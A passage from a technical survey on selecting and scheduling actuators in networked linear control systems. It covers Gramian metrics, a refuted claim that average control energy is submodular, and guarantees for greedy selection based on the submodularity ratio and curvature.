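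For each eigenvalue, Ballotta and Joseph list every group of g actuators that can control its eigenvectors. They then use an integer linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables) to select the fewest actuators that include at least one complete group for every eigenvalue. Standard software can often solve such programmes exactly without trying every set of actuators. Listing the groups can be slow, because one eigenvalue may have as many as "m choose g" of them, where m is the number of candidate actuators.

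The problem is simpler if, for each eigenvalue with g independent eigenvectors, any g of the actuators that act on those eigenvectors can control them. Only the number of actuators then matters, and the problem becomes set multicover. If no eigenvalue has more than one independent eigenvector, it becomes ordinary set cover. In random networks where every node could have an actuator, the first condition almost always held when links ran in both directions, but networks with one-way links had to be densely connected to satisfy it.

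Ballotta and Joseph extend the programme to f failures by requiring a group of g + f actuators for each eigenvalue, any g of which can control its eigenvectors. This condition is sufficient but, contrary to their claim, not necessary. Take two unconnected nodes with equal decay rates and four actuators, two that act only on node 1 and two that act only on node 2. The system remains controllable after losing any one actuator, but every group of three contains two actuators on the same node, so no group meets the condition and the programme finds no solution. This problem does not arise when each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector.

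Even in small systems, an exact method can find a solution with fewer actuators than greedy selection does. Suppose six unconnected nodes have different decay rates, and the available actuators act on nodes {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Greedy selection takes the third actuator first because it acts on four eigenvectors, and then needs both of the others. The integer programme chooses only the first two. In Ballotta and Joseph's tests on random networks, where each actuator acted on one or two nodes, greedy selection used up to three times as many actuators as the programme in networks of up to 50 nodes. In larger networks, both methods needed only one. The programme's running time grew much faster with network size than greedy selection's did, but it remained practical at the sizes they tested.

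## 2016 to 2021: a refuted claim about average energy, and weaker guarantees

The log determinant measures the volume of reachable states, but a designer who wants to limit control effort may care more about average energy, tr(W⁻¹). The corresponding metric, f(S) = −tr(W_S⁻¹), is monotone but not submodular, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee for greedy selection does not apply to it. The lack of submodularity contradicts a theorem that Summers and colleagues published in 2014, which stated that the metric, like the log determinant, is monotone and submodular whenever baseline actuators make every Gramian invertible.

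### The faulty step

The proof follows the same path between two Gramians as the proof for the log determinant. Let W(θ) = W_S + θ(W_T − W_S), with θ running from 0 to 1. At each point on the path, the marginal gain of actuator a is

g(θ) = tr(W(θ)⁻¹) − tr((W(θ) + W_a)⁻¹).

When a matrix X changes at rate D, its inverse changes at rate −X⁻¹DX⁻¹. The derivative of the gain is therefore

g'(θ) = tr[((W(θ) + W_a)⁻² − W(θ)⁻²)(W_T − W_S)].

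The corresponding formula for the log determinant has the power −1 where this one has −2. For −1, the proof needs only the fact that inversion reverses the matrix order. For −2, let U = (W(θ) + W_a)⁻¹ and V = W(θ)⁻¹. Then U ≼ V, but the proof needs U² ≼ V², which does not always follow for matrices, although it would for positive numbers.

Olshevsky shows this with

U = [[10, 6], [6, 10]] and V = diag(80, 11).

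The difference V − U is [[70, −6], [−6, 1]], which has a positive trace and a determinant of 34, so U ≼ V. The squares are U² = [[136, 120], [120, 136]] and V² = diag(6400, 121). For x = (0, 1), x'U²x is 136 and x'V²x is 121, so U² ≼ V² does not hold.

This happens because x'Ux measures only how far U sends x in x's own direction, while x'U²x is the squared length of Ux, which also counts any sideways movement. For x = (0, 1), Ux is (6, 10) and Vx is (0, 11), so Vx reaches further in the direction of x, but Ux is longer.

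Raising matrices to a power between 0 and 1 preserves their order, by the Löwner–Heinz inequality, but raising them to a power above 1 may not. Sagnol's general theorem therefore covers the log determinant, whose derivative is W⁻¹, but not average energy, whose derivative involves W⁻².

### Why the gains can grow

The proof is wrong, and a small example shows that the theorem is also false. The example has two unconnected nodes that decay at rate 1/2, and baseline actuators whose Gramian is diag(1, 4). Candidate actuator a has the column (2, 2) and pushes both nodes equally, while candidate b has the column (0, 4) and acts only on node 2.

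| Added to the baseline | Energy to move node 1 | Energy to move node 2 | tr(W⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| a | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.542 |
| b | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| a and b | 0.231 | 0.048 | 0.279 |

Adding actuator a lowers the average energy by 0.708 if b is absent and by 0.771 if b is present. To move only node 1 using a, the controller has to stop node 2 from moving. This takes less energy with actuator b, so a becomes more useful.

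If each actuator acted on only one of these nodes, every Gramian would be diagonal. Squaring preserves the order of diagonal matrices with no negative entries, so the gains would diminish as the theorem claims. The theorem can fail only when the actuators' Gramians have different eigenvectors, which is normal in a connected network.

### The published counterexamples

Olshevsky worked backwards from U and V to a placement problem with the same two unconnected nodes and five actuators. The actuators' columns are approximately (16, 0), (0, 39.2), (50.6, −30.4), (0, 10.1) and (1, 64). Adding actuators 3 and 4 lowers tr(W⁻¹) by 0.003449 when actuators 1 and 2 are in use, and by 0.003509 when actuator 5 is also in use.

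Submodularity concerns one actuator at a time, but it also rules this out, because we could add the pair one after the other and compare each step. Actuator 3 alone violates submodularity, since it saves 0.003401 without actuator 5 and 0.003505 with it. The differences are small, so Olshevsky gives the pair's savings as exact fractions, which readers can check without trusting software.

Olshevsky then embeds this example in a stable six-node system with a symmetric matrix A and actuators that each act directly on a single node. In suitable coordinates, two of the six states decay very fast, so moving them takes far more energy than moving the rest, and they dominate the average. The savings are about 250,000 on the smaller set and 252,000 on the larger, so the theorem fails even when A is symmetric and each actuator acts on a single node.

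Summers and colleagues had found the error independently, and their correction gives a five-node system in which the gain grows much more. Each actuator again acts on one node.

| Nodes with actuators | tr(W⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 515 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 388 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 420 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 226 |

If only nodes 3 and 5 have actuators, adding one at node 4 reduces the average energy from 515 to 420, a saving of 95. If node 2 also has an actuator, adding one at node 4 reduces it from 388 to 226, a saving of 162. The theorem requires the second saving to be no larger than the first. Summers and colleagues call this strong numerical evidence, since it relies on software, and refer to Olshevsky for an analytical counterexample.

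Statisticians had met the same problem earlier. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) studies Bayesian A-optimality, a criterion for choosing experiments that measures how much they reduce the total variance of unknown parameters. The remaining variance is tr((Λ + σ⁻²XX')⁻¹), where Λ describes what the statistician knew beforehand, σ² is the noise variance and each column of X describes one experiment. This is the average-energy formula for unconnected nodes, with Λ as the baseline Gramian. Bian and colleagues credit Andreas Krause and co-workers with showing in 2008 that the criterion is not submodular in general, six years before the theorem about actuators appeared.

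### What else was wrong

The theorems on the trace, the log determinant and the rank still hold. The 2014 paper also has a corollary, about steering selected outcomes, that −tr((CWC')⁻¹) is submodular. The correction does not mention it, but the corollary is also false, because setting C to the identity gives the false theorem. It holds for a single outcome, because CWC' is then a number and the energy saved by adding an actuator shrinks as that number grows.

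Several other papers contain the same mistake:

- Cortesi and colleagues state the false theorem in their companion paper.
- Tzoumas and colleagues claim that tr((W + εI)⁻¹) is supermodular for small ε, which Olshevsky's six-node system contradicts.
- Iman Shames and Tyler Summers used the argument in work on designing rigid networks, where the aim is to fix the network's shape.
- Summers, Shames and colleagues, in *Correction to "Topology design for optimal network coherence"*, withdraw a claim about adding links to a network.

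The last of these concerns nodes that keep averaging their values with their neighbours' while noise disturbs them. The score, the trace of the pseudoinverse of the network's Laplacian matrix, is proportional to the variance that the noise causes. In a chain of five nodes with an extra link from 2 to 4, adding a link from 3 to 5 lowers the score by 0.617. If the network also has a link from 1 to 3, adding the link from 3 to 5 lowers the score by 0.660.

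The survey *Submodularity in Input Node Selection for Networked Systems* (2016) also presented the supermodularity of tr(W⁻¹) as an established result, a few months before Olshevsky refuted it.

The error means that lazy evaluation is unsafe for average energy, as it is for the worst-case metric, and that greedy selection can miss most of the possible improvement. Suppose the two unconnected nodes have a baseline Gramian of diag(1, 100), and we can add two of three actuators with columns (10, 1000), (0, 1000) and (0.2, 0). Individually, they reduce average energy by 0.020, 0.010 and 0.038, so greedy selection takes the weak third actuator and then the first, for a total reduction of 0.058. The first two together would have reduced it by 0.990, so greedy selection achieves about 6 percent of the possible improvement. More extreme columns can make this fraction as small as we like.

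Therefore, no constant fraction can hold for every system. A guarantee must depend on a property of the particular system that limits how much the gains can grow.

### The submodularity ratio and curvature

Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced such a measure in 2011 for problems in statistics. The submodularity ratio γ of a monotone set function f is the largest number for which

sum of Δ(a | S) over a in Ω outside S ≥ γ [f(S ∪ Ω) − f(S)]

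for all sets S and Ω. On the left, we add each member of Ω to S separately and total the gains. On the right, we add them all together. If f is submodular, the separate gains are never smaller in total than the joint gain, so γ = 1. If some actuators are useful only in combination, γ is lower. In the example with actuators a and b, the separate gains are 0.708 and 0.2 and the joint gain is 0.971, which gives γ = 0.935.

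The curvature α measures how much an actuator's gain can shrink. It is the smallest number for which

Δ(a | S ∪ Ω) ≥ (1 − α) Δ(a | S)

whenever a is outside both sets. If gains never shrink, then α = 0 and f is supermodular. If some actuator becomes worthless once others are present, α = 1. Both γ and α lie between 0 and 1, and a modular function has γ = 1 and α = 0.

Bian and colleagues proved that greedy selection achieves at least

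(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

of the largest possible improvement over the starting set. When α = 0, this expression takes its limiting value, γ. The proof adapts the one for 1 − 1/e. Let O be the best set of k actuators, measure f from its starting value so that f(∅) = 0, and suppose first that greedy selection never picks a member of O.

1. By the definition of curvature, the t greedy picks still add at least (1 − α)f(S_t) when O is already in place. So f(S_t ∪ O) is at least f(O) + (1 − α)f(S_t).
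2. Adding O to S_t therefore gains at least f(O) − αf(S_t).
3. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of O's members total at least γ times that amount. At least one member, and so the next greedy pick, gains (γ/k)(f(O) − αf(S_t)) or more.
4. Repeating this k times gives f(S_k) ≥ (1/α)(1 − (1 − αγ/k)^k) f(O), which is at least the stated fraction of f(O).

When greedy selection picks members of O, step 1 fails for those picks. Bian and colleagues use linear programmes to show that these cases are never worse than those in which it picks none.

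| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| γ = 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |

When γ = 1 and α = 1, the guarantee is 63 percent, as in the original theorem. Halving γ reduces it to 39 percent. Low curvature (small α) improves the guarantee substantially when γ is near 1, but hardly at all when γ is small. Since α cannot exceed 1, a designer who knows only γ can use 1 − e^(−γ) as the guarantee.

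For every γ above zero and every α, Bian and colleagues construct a function on which greedy selection may achieve only the minimum that the bound guarantees for k picks. A better guarantee therefore needs more information than γ and α. A designer can also compensate by adding actuators. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, a greedy set of 2k actuators achieves at least 63 percent of the improvement from the best k.

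The recursion also helps with the reverse problem of finding the fewest actuators that meet a required average energy. Olshevsky left open the question of the best possible guarantee for this problem. If k actuators can meet the requirement, greedy selection comes within η of it after about (k/γ) ln(g/η) picks, where g is the initial gap. This is 1/γ times the number for a submodular metric, so the bound is useful only if γ is not too small.

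The same theory gives a guarantee for the determinant itself, whereas the earlier guarantee applied only to its logarithm. Bian and colleagues consider determinants of the form det(I + σ⁻²Σ), where Σ is a covariance matrix. These determinants are supermodular, so α = 0 and the guarantee equals γ. Their lower bound for γ falls quickly as the number of choices grows. For seven choices, the bound is 7/127, or 5.5 percent, if all the eigenvalues of I + σ⁻²Σ are 2.

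### Bounds for the two energy metrics

Calculating γ exactly for M candidates takes on the order of 2^(2M) comparisons, which is harder than trying every set. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, by Tyler Summers and Maryam Kamgarpour, instead derives bounds from the eigenvalues of a few Gramians.

For average energy, they assume baseline actuators that make the system controllable. Let m be the lowest smallest eigenvalue that the Gramian has after the designer adds any one candidate to the baseline. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue with every candidate in use. Then

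γ ≥ (smallest tr(W_a) / largest tr(W_a)) × (m/Λ)²,

where the traces cover all the candidates. The idea is that adding an actuator raises the eigenvalues by a total of tr(W_a), and raising an eigenvalue λ by a small amount saves about 1/λ² times that amount. The bound follows from assuming that separate additions save energy only at the rate 1/Λ², while joint additions save it at the rate 1/m².

This bound is always positive, so greedy selection on average energy has some guarantee, but the guarantee can be almost useless. In the example with actuators a and b, the bound is 0.0008, while the true ratio is 0.935. In a network where m is a millionth of Λ, the bound is at most 10⁻¹².

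Summers and Kamgarpour also state, incorrectly, that 1 − α is at least as large as the same expression. Suppose one node has a baseline Gramian of 0.01 and two actuators that each add 1. The first actuator saves 99 units of energy and the second saves 0.49, so α is 0.995, but their formula implies that it is at most 0.75. The proof omits the case where only the baseline is in use, in which the smallest eigenvalue can be below m. Replacing m with the baseline's own smallest eigenvalue corrects the bound. The bound on γ and the guarantee 1 − e^(−γ) still hold.

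For the worst-case metric, λmin(W), their bound is

γ ≥ (smallest λmin(W_a)) / (largest λmax(W_a)).

The numerator is zero unless every candidate makes the whole system controllable on its own, which Summers and Kamgarpour call an unreasonable requirement for large, sparse networks. Baseline actuators don't help, because the proof uses only the smallest eigenvalue of each new actuator's own Gramian. That eigenvalue is zero if the new actuator can't reach some direction, even if the baseline already reaches it.

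A better proof could not remove this problem in general. In the earlier example with two unconnected nodes and an identity baseline, neither actuator alone raises the smallest eigenvalue, but together they raise it by 1. The true value of γ is therefore zero, and greedy selection has no guarantee of this kind.

### How close real cases come to submodular

Because the bounds are so loose, Summers and Kamgarpour also estimated γ and α by sampling. They generated three types of 50-node network with random link strengths, and shifted each matrix A to make it stable. The types were Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every possible link is equally likely; Barabási–Albert networks, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many links, which creates hubs; and L-shaped meshes. For each type, they tested the definitions of γ and α for average energy on 5,000 random pairs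 of sets.

| Network | Sampled γ | Average α | Largest α | Guarantee if γ = 1, at the largest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 1 | 0.010 | 0.72 | 71% |
| Barabási–Albert | 1 | 0.009 | 0.66 | 73% |
| L-shaped mesh | 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 63% |

No sample violated the inequality for submodularity. Summers and Kamgarpour point out that a curvature of 0.01 would guarantee 99.5 percent of the optimum for a submodular function, but 0.01 is only the average. The theorem uses the largest α over all pairs of sets, which gives the much lower figures in the last column. Even these figures are optimistic, because 5,000 samples are unlikely to include the worst pair. The test for γ can also miss a few actuators that reinforce one another, because it sums the gains of every member of Ω and the gains of the other members may offset the shortfall.

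To make every Gramian invertible, they added εI to BB' in the Lyapunov equation, which is equivalent to putting a weak baseline actuator at every node. This differs from adding εI to the Gramian directly, because the weak inputs also spread through the network.

They then compared greedy selection with exhaustive search on networks small enough to check every set. Each network had 16 nodes and four actuators to place, which gives 1,820 possible sets. They generated 500 instances of each of several network types. On average, greedy selection achieved over 90 percent of the best value for both average energy and the worst-case metric, and it often found the best set. This is stronger evidence for typical performance than the sampled ratios, because it measures the outcome directly. But an average can hide very poor results, and 16 nodes is a small network.

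Bian and colleagues found similar results for choosing experiments. With 14 data points from a housing dataset, greedy selection came close to the best possible A-optimality score. They also compared it with semidefinite programming, a standard method that solves a relaxed, continuous version of the problem. Greedy selection's solutions were as good or better in such tests, and with 250 candidate experiments it took 11 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for semidefinite programming.

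### The cost of feedback control

Gramian metrics measure the effort needed to reach a state by a deadline, without counting what happens on the way. Many controllers have a different task, which is to keep a system near its desired state as disturbances push it away. A standard measure for this task, called the linear-quadratic cost, adds the squared deviation of the state to the squared size of the input and integrates the sum over time:

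∫ (|x(t)|² + |u(t)|²) dt.

The lowest possible cost from a starting state x₀ is x₀'Px₀, where the matrix P solves the Riccati equation

A'P + PA − PB_S B_S'P + I = 0.

The average cost over random starting states of unit length is tr(P)/n. Actuators still enter through B_S B_S', the sum of b_i b_i' over the chosen set, but P depends on that sum through a quadratic equation. For a stable system, the cost is finite even without actuators, so no baseline is needed.

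In 2016 Tyler Summers studied actuator placement with optimal-control costs, which are in general neither submodular nor supermodular. With tr(P) as the cost, an actuator can reduce the cost by less or by more when another is already in place. For a single node that decays at rate 1/2, the cost is 1 with no actuator. An actuator with b² = 2 reduces it to 0.5, and a second, identical actuator reduces it only to 0.39. In the two-node example where greedy selection failed on average energy, the reduction grows instead. Adding the actuator (10, 1000) to the baseline lowers tr(P) by 0.10, but adding it when (0, 1000) is already in place lowers tr(P) by 0.49.

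Summers and Kamgarpour note that greedy selection had nevertheless worked very well in experiments on many such problems. Their eigenvalue bounds for the Gramian metrics do not cover the feedback cost, but the general guarantee in terms of γ and α applies to any monotone metric.

### Greedy selection when the final set must be controllable

In *Actuator Placement for Optimizing Network Performance under Controllability Constraints*, Guo, Karaca and colleagues reduce the risk that greedy selection places all K actuators and still leaves the system uncontrollable. They minimise average energy, with a small εI added to the Gramian, but consider only sets that can be extended to a structurally controllable set of K actuators. They assume that every node can influence every other through some path.

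These permitted sets form a matroid, which means that any subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and that a smaller permitted set can always be enlarged with some member of a larger one and remain permitted. Greedy selection can therefore always add another actuator until it has K. At each step, the algorithm uses maximum matching to check whether a candidate is permitted.

Guo and colleagues proved that this method achieves at least

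γ³/(γ³ + 1)

of the largest possible improvement. They use a stricter definition of γ, which compares the gains of one actuator at a time: γΔ(a | S ∪ U) ≤ Δ(a | S) for all sets S and U. Under this definition, the example with actuators a and b has γ = 0.76 instead of 0.935, because b saves 0.2 alone and 0.263 after a. The guarantee is then 31 percent. It is 50 percent when γ = 1, and only 11 percent when γ = 0.5.

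A designer who knows the stricter ratio can also use it to make lazy evaluation safe again for average energy, because dividing an actuator's old gain by the ratio gives a valid upper limit on its current gain.

The guarantee is still measured from the empty set, where the modified average-energy metric equals n/ε. In one test with 23 nodes and eight actuators, the inequalities used in the proof held with γ = 1, the best possible value. Even so, the guarantee ruled out only sets with an energy above about 90,000, while the best set's energy was 6,053.

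### Starting from the full set

*Actuator Placement under Structural Controllability using Forward and Reverse Greedy Algorithms* adds a method that avoids the empty set. Reverse greedy selection starts with every actuator in place and repeatedly removes the one whose loss raises the average energy least, as long as the remaining actuators still include a permitted set of K. Its guarantee compares two increases over the energy of the full set, F(V):

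F(reverse) − F(V) ≤ Z [F(best) − F(V)].

The factor Z depends on the number of removals, N, and on the submodularity ratio and curvature of the energy increases that removals cause. Write these as γ_r and α_r:

Z = (γ_r/(1 − γ_r)) × ((2N + 1)^((1 − γ_r)/(γ_r(1 − α_r))) − 1).

With γ_r = 0.9 and α_r = 0.1, Z is about 5.2 for 20 removals and 8.3 for 100. The bound is loose even for a modular metric, where reverse greedy selection always finds the best set but the bound is still a factor of ln(2N + 1).

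Removal also swaps the roles of the two measures, so γ_r equals one minus the curvature for adding actuators. Overlap between actuators only diminishes the gains when we add them, but it causes problems when we remove them. If two actuators duplicate each other, removing either one has little effect, but the other may then become indispensable. In the 23-node test, γ_r was below 0.01, which made the reverse guarantee useless too.

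The next table compares the energies in that test and in a model of a power grid with 118 buses, where the actuators inject power at 50 or 70 of the buses. The grid has far too many possible actuator sets to check, so the comparison there is with the best of 100,000 random structurally controllable sets.

| Problem | Forward greedy | Reverse greedy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 nodes, 8 actuators | 9,227 | 12,126 | 6,053 (the best set) |
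| 118 buses, 50 actuators | 7.0 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁹ (random) |
| 118 buses, 70 actuators | 1.9 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁶ (random) |

On the grid, both methods did far better than random search. On the 23-node network, forward selection needed 52 percent more energy than the best set, and reverse selection needed twice as much.

Greedy selection did worse on twenty further random networks of 23 nodes. Forward selection beat reverse selection in ten networks and lost to it in the other ten, but the best of 10,000 random sets, at most about 2 percent of the 490,314 possible sets, beat both in 18 networks. In one network, forward selection needed almost six times as much energy as the best random set. The average of over 90 percent that Summers and Kamgarpour found therefore does not hold for every kind of network, and for a problem this small, random search is a better choice than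 either greedy method.

Forward selection may do poorly on these networks because it favours hubs. A node with many links influences many others, so adding it early gives a large gain, but it may contribute little to the final set. In the first 23-node test, the nodes that forward selection chose had 54 links in total, compared with 35 for reverse selection and 30 for the best set.

The paper recommends running both methods and keeping the better set. Reverse selection adds little computing time. The twenty reverse runs took 665 seconds, compared with 8,205 for the twenty forward runs, because reverse selection needed fewer of the slow checks for structural controllability.

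## 2016 to 2026: choosing actuators moment by moment, or in shares

The methods so far choose k sites and run each one at full strength throughout. A controller can instead switch between actuators over time, which is the scheduling problem, or divide a fixed control budget among many sites in unequal shares. The Gramian is still a sum in both cases, so much of the earlier theory still applies.

### Taking turns

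A controller that reaches its actuators over a shared communication channel may be able to signal only a few of them at once. Kondapi, Sriram and colleagues (2024) design schedules for this case in *Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical Systems*. Ballotta and colleagues point out that constant use can also wear machinery out.

Scheduling papers mostly use discrete time, where x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Suppose A is the identity, so each of n nodes keeps its value until an input changes it. An actuator fixed at one node controls only that node, but an actuator that moves from node to node can set all n values in n steps.

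Geethu Joseph and Chandra Murthy proved a general version of this in 2021. If a system is controllable with all its actuators, it is also controllable with at most s active per step, provided that s is at least 1 and at least n − rank(A). The rank matters because the last step produces the state Ax + Bu. Ax always lies in the range of A, so the last inputs have to supply the other n − rank(A) dimensions. If the model comes from sampling a continuous system every h units of time, its matrix is exp(Ah), which always has full rank, so one active actuator per step is enough.

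Using fewer actuators at once takes longer. When s is no larger than the rank of B, full control takes at least n/s steps and at most n − s + 1. The controller can use the same schedule for every starting state and every target.

### Diminishing returns over time

If actuator j acts with r steps still to follow, a unit input changes the final state by Aʳb_j. The Gramian of a schedule S is therefore

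W_S = sum of (Aʳb_j)(Aʳb_j)' over all pairs (r, j) in S.

This has the same form as the Gramian of a set of actuators, with actuator-time pairs in place of actuators. The proof that the log determinant is submodular assumes only that the baseline W₀ is positive definite and that the added terms have no negative eigenvalues. The same proof therefore applies to schedules, so log det(W₀ + W_S) is monotone and submodular over actuator-time pairs.

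The older proof settles whether the log determinant is submodular or supermodular over schedules when there is a baseline, and the trace is modular because it adds up over pairs. Ballotta and colleagues were therefore too cautious when they wrote in October 2026 that nobody had proved or disproved either property for the common Gramian metrics.

Neither average energy nor the worst-case metric is submodular over schedules, because the earlier counterexamples also apply here. If A is the identity, an input has the same effect whenever it occurs, so each pair contributes b_j b_j', just as each actuator did in the examples with two unconnected nodes.

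Sensor scheduling is harder because random disturbances make old measurements less informative, so the contributions from different time steps don't add up. Ballotta and colleagues describe counterexamples by Jawaid and Smith (2015), in which even the log determinant of the final estimation error does not have diminishing returns.

### A limit on every step

If at most s actuators can be active at each step, the permitted schedules form a matroid, like the permitted sets of actuators in Guo and colleagues' method. Removing pairs from a schedule never breaks the limit, and a smaller permitted schedule can always take in some pair from a larger one. If a permitted schedule Q has more pairs than a permitted schedule P, then Q has more active actuators than P at some step. P must have fewer than s active actuators at that step, so it can add one of Q's that it lacks.

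An overall limit of k actuators is also a matroid constraint, but a spending limit may not be. With 3 units to spend, a designer can buy one actuator that costs 3 or two that cost 1 each, but can't add either cheap one to the expensive one.

Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that, for a monotone submodular metric f, greedy selection under a matroid constraint achieves at least half of the best possible improvement. To prove this for schedules, let S be the greedy schedule and O the best one, each with s pairs in every step.

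1. Match each pair in O with a pair in S from the same step, and match any pair that is in both with itself.
2. When greedy selection added a pair g, that step had room for its partner o. So g gained at least as much as o would have gained then.
3. By diminishing returns, o would gain no more if added to the finished schedule S. The total improvement from greedy selection is therefore at least the sum of Δ(o | S) over O.
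4. That sum is at least f(S ∪ O) − f(S), which is at least f(O) − f(S).

Greedy selection achieves at least half of the best possible improvement in the metric. A slower randomised method, published by Gruia Călinescu and co-workers in 2011, restores the 1 − 1/e guarantee for any matroid.

Achieving half of the improvement may still leave the system uncontrollable. For example, when A = diag(1/2, 0), node 1's value halves at each step and node 2's drops to zero. The two actuators have columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the controller can use one actuator in each of two steps.

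| | Node 1's actuator | Node 2's actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the first step | diag(1, 0) | 0 |
| Used in the last step | diag(4, 0) | diag(0, 1) |

Greedy selection first picks node 1 in the last step, because that choice contributes the most. Only the first step is then left, and an input to node 2 in that step has no effect by the end. The best remaining result is W = diag(5, 0), which leaves node 2 uncontrolled, whereas using node 1 first and node 2 last would have given the identity. With a baseline of 10⁻⁸ times the identity, greedy selection still achieves 54 percent of the best improvement in the log determinant. This share approaches 50 percent as the baseline shrinks, so the guarantee of one half for greedy selection cannot be improved.

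In a 2024 paper, Ballotta and colleagues report a dead end of this kind and a remedy. The modified algorithm first reserves places in each step for actuators that supply directions the dynamics can't reach later, then fills the remaining places greedily. In the example, it would reserve the last step for node 2.

### The 2024 greedy scheduler

Kondapi and colleagues minimise average energy over n steps. Because tr(W⁻¹) is infinite for most partial schedules, they use tr((W + εI)⁻¹) and proceed as follows:

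1. Start with no pairs and a chosen ε.
2. Add the permitted pair that lowers the modified energy most. Once a step has s active actuators, exclude its remaining pairs.
3. When every step is full, check the rank of W. If it is below n, divide ε by a fixed number greater than 1 and start again.

Lowering ε increases the penalty for each uncontrolled direction. Kondapi and colleagues prove that, once ε is small enough, the next pick raises the rank if any permitted pair can. But in the example above, the algorithm makes the same first choice for every ε and never stops. They acknowledge that this can happen in principle, but it never did in their experiments.

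Average energy isn't submodular, so Kondapi and colleagues' guarantee depends on the stricter submodularity ratio γ, which compares gains one element at a time. The guaranteed share of the improvement is γ/2. They show that γ is at least ε/(ε + λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W with every actuator always on. If n = 20, λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the modified energy is 20,000 for the empty schedule, and this bound guarantees only that it is at most about 19,999 for the chosen one. They acknowledge that the bound is loose.

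Their simulations, on random networks of 20 nodes with an actuator at each, are more encouraging. With 10 or 15 actuators active per step, a changing schedule needed little more energy than using all 20, and less than a fixed set of the same size. In a second test with 50 actuators, the energy was roughly inversely proportional to the fraction active, so using a tenth of them at a time took about ten times the energy. A representative sample of the pairs would give the same result, because a Gramian a tenth as large means ten times the energy.

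Other schedulers minimise the linear-quadratic cost of feedback control. In 2019, Luiz Chamon and co-workers proved a guarantee for greedy selection in the version of this problem without random disturbances. Ballotta and colleagues print the guarantee as though the greedy cost were at most half the optimal cost, which is impossible. Kondapi and colleagues correctly apply the fraction to the improvement over using no actuators.

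### A few inputs on average

If the limit applies only to the average number of active actuators, a much stronger theorem is available. Milad Siami, Alex Olshevsky and Ali Jadbabaie published it in 2021, and Ballotta and colleagues describe it in their survey. Let W be the Gramian with every actuator on for all T steps. For any average d above 1 and any T of at least n, an algorithm can choose at most dT actuator-time pairs, and a weight for each, so that

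(1 − δ)W ≼ W_S ≼ (1 + δ)W, where δ = 2/(√r + 1/√r) and r = dT/n.

The error δ depends only on r, the number of activations per state variable, and not on how many actuators are available or how the network is connected. Since the inequality holds in every direction, the same schedule approximates the trace, the average energy and the worst-case metric. The energy needed to reach any state rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − δ).

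| Activations per state variable, r | Error δ | Largest rise in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 17.5 times |
| 4 | 80% | 5 times |
| 10 | 57% | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 20% | 1.25 times |

The method comes from graph sparsification, which replaces a dense network with a few reweighted links that preserve its overall behaviour. It first multiplies each vector Aʳb_j by W^(−1/2), so that the contributions of all the pairs sum to the identity. It then adds weighted pairs one at a time, keeping the eigenvalues of the running total between two barriers, and raises both barriers by fixed amounts after each choice. The final ratio between the barriers is small enough to give the bound. The method takes on the order of dm(Tn)² steps for m actuators.

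A weight of c amplifies an input by √c, but the energy computed from the Gramian is the energy before amplification. Suppose a single node holds its value and has m identical actuators of unit strength. Using all of them for T steps gives a Gramian of mT. Any dT unweighted activations give dT, so reaching a given state takes m/d times as much energy. Weights of m/d restore the original Gramian, but the energy after amplification is still m/d times as high. The theorem therefore lets a few actuators replace many only if they can act more strongly, which is consistent with the simulations by Kondapi and colleagues, in which weaker total actuation required more energy.

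An average limit also lets the schedule use many actuators in the same step, which a shared channel may not allow. Kondapi and colleagues adapted the sparsification algorithms to a limit on every step and compared them with their own greedy method on systems with 100 states and 50 actuators. The greedy schedules generally needed less energy, especially when few actuators could act at once.

Ballotta and colleagues mistakenly include the log determinant among the metrics whose relative error is small. Multiplying W by a constant adds to the log determinant instead of scaling it. The theorem limits the change to n log(1/(1 − δ)), which is 11 for 50 states and r = 100.

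### Dividing a control budget

Sato and Terasaki's scores divide one unit of squared input strength among the sites instead of choosing k of them. If site i's share is p_i, the Gramian is

W(p) = sum of p_i W_i over all sites.

Choosing shares is much easier than placement. The log determinant is concave in W, and W is linear in p, so any local maximum is also the global maximum and standard convex optimisation finds it. Optimising over shares requires only concavity, which does not guarantee submodularity. Average energy and the smallest eigenvalue are therefore also easy to optimise over shares, even though neither has diminishing returns over sets.

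Sato and Terasaki call the shares that maximise log det W(p) the volumetric controllability score, and the shares that minimise tr(W(p)⁻¹) the average-energy controllability score. The shares of 0.67 and 0.58 for node 1 in the two-node example follow from a short calculation. If p is the share of node 1, the two Gramians combine to

W(p) = [[p/2, p/4], [p/4, 1/2 − p/4]].

The Gramian's determinant is (4p − 3p²)/16, which is largest at p = 2/3. The average-energy metric is (8 + 4p)/(4p − 3p²), which is smallest when 3p² + 12p − 8 = 0, so p is about 0.58. The other two metrics give shares different from both of these.

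| Metric | Best share for node 1 |
|---|---|
| Trace | 1 |
| Log determinant (volumetric score) | 0.67 |
| Average energy (average-energy score) | 0.58 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.55 |

Different shares can perform almost equally well. The lowest possible tr(W⁻¹) here is 7.87, and both the volumetric shares and an equal split give 8.00.

The log determinant rises with site i's share at the rate g_i = tr(W(p)⁻¹W_i). The shares are optimal for this metric exactly when g_i equals n for every site with a positive share and is at most n for the rest. In the example, both values of g_i are 2 at the optimum. For any other shares, the log determinant is below its maximum by at most the largest g_i minus n.

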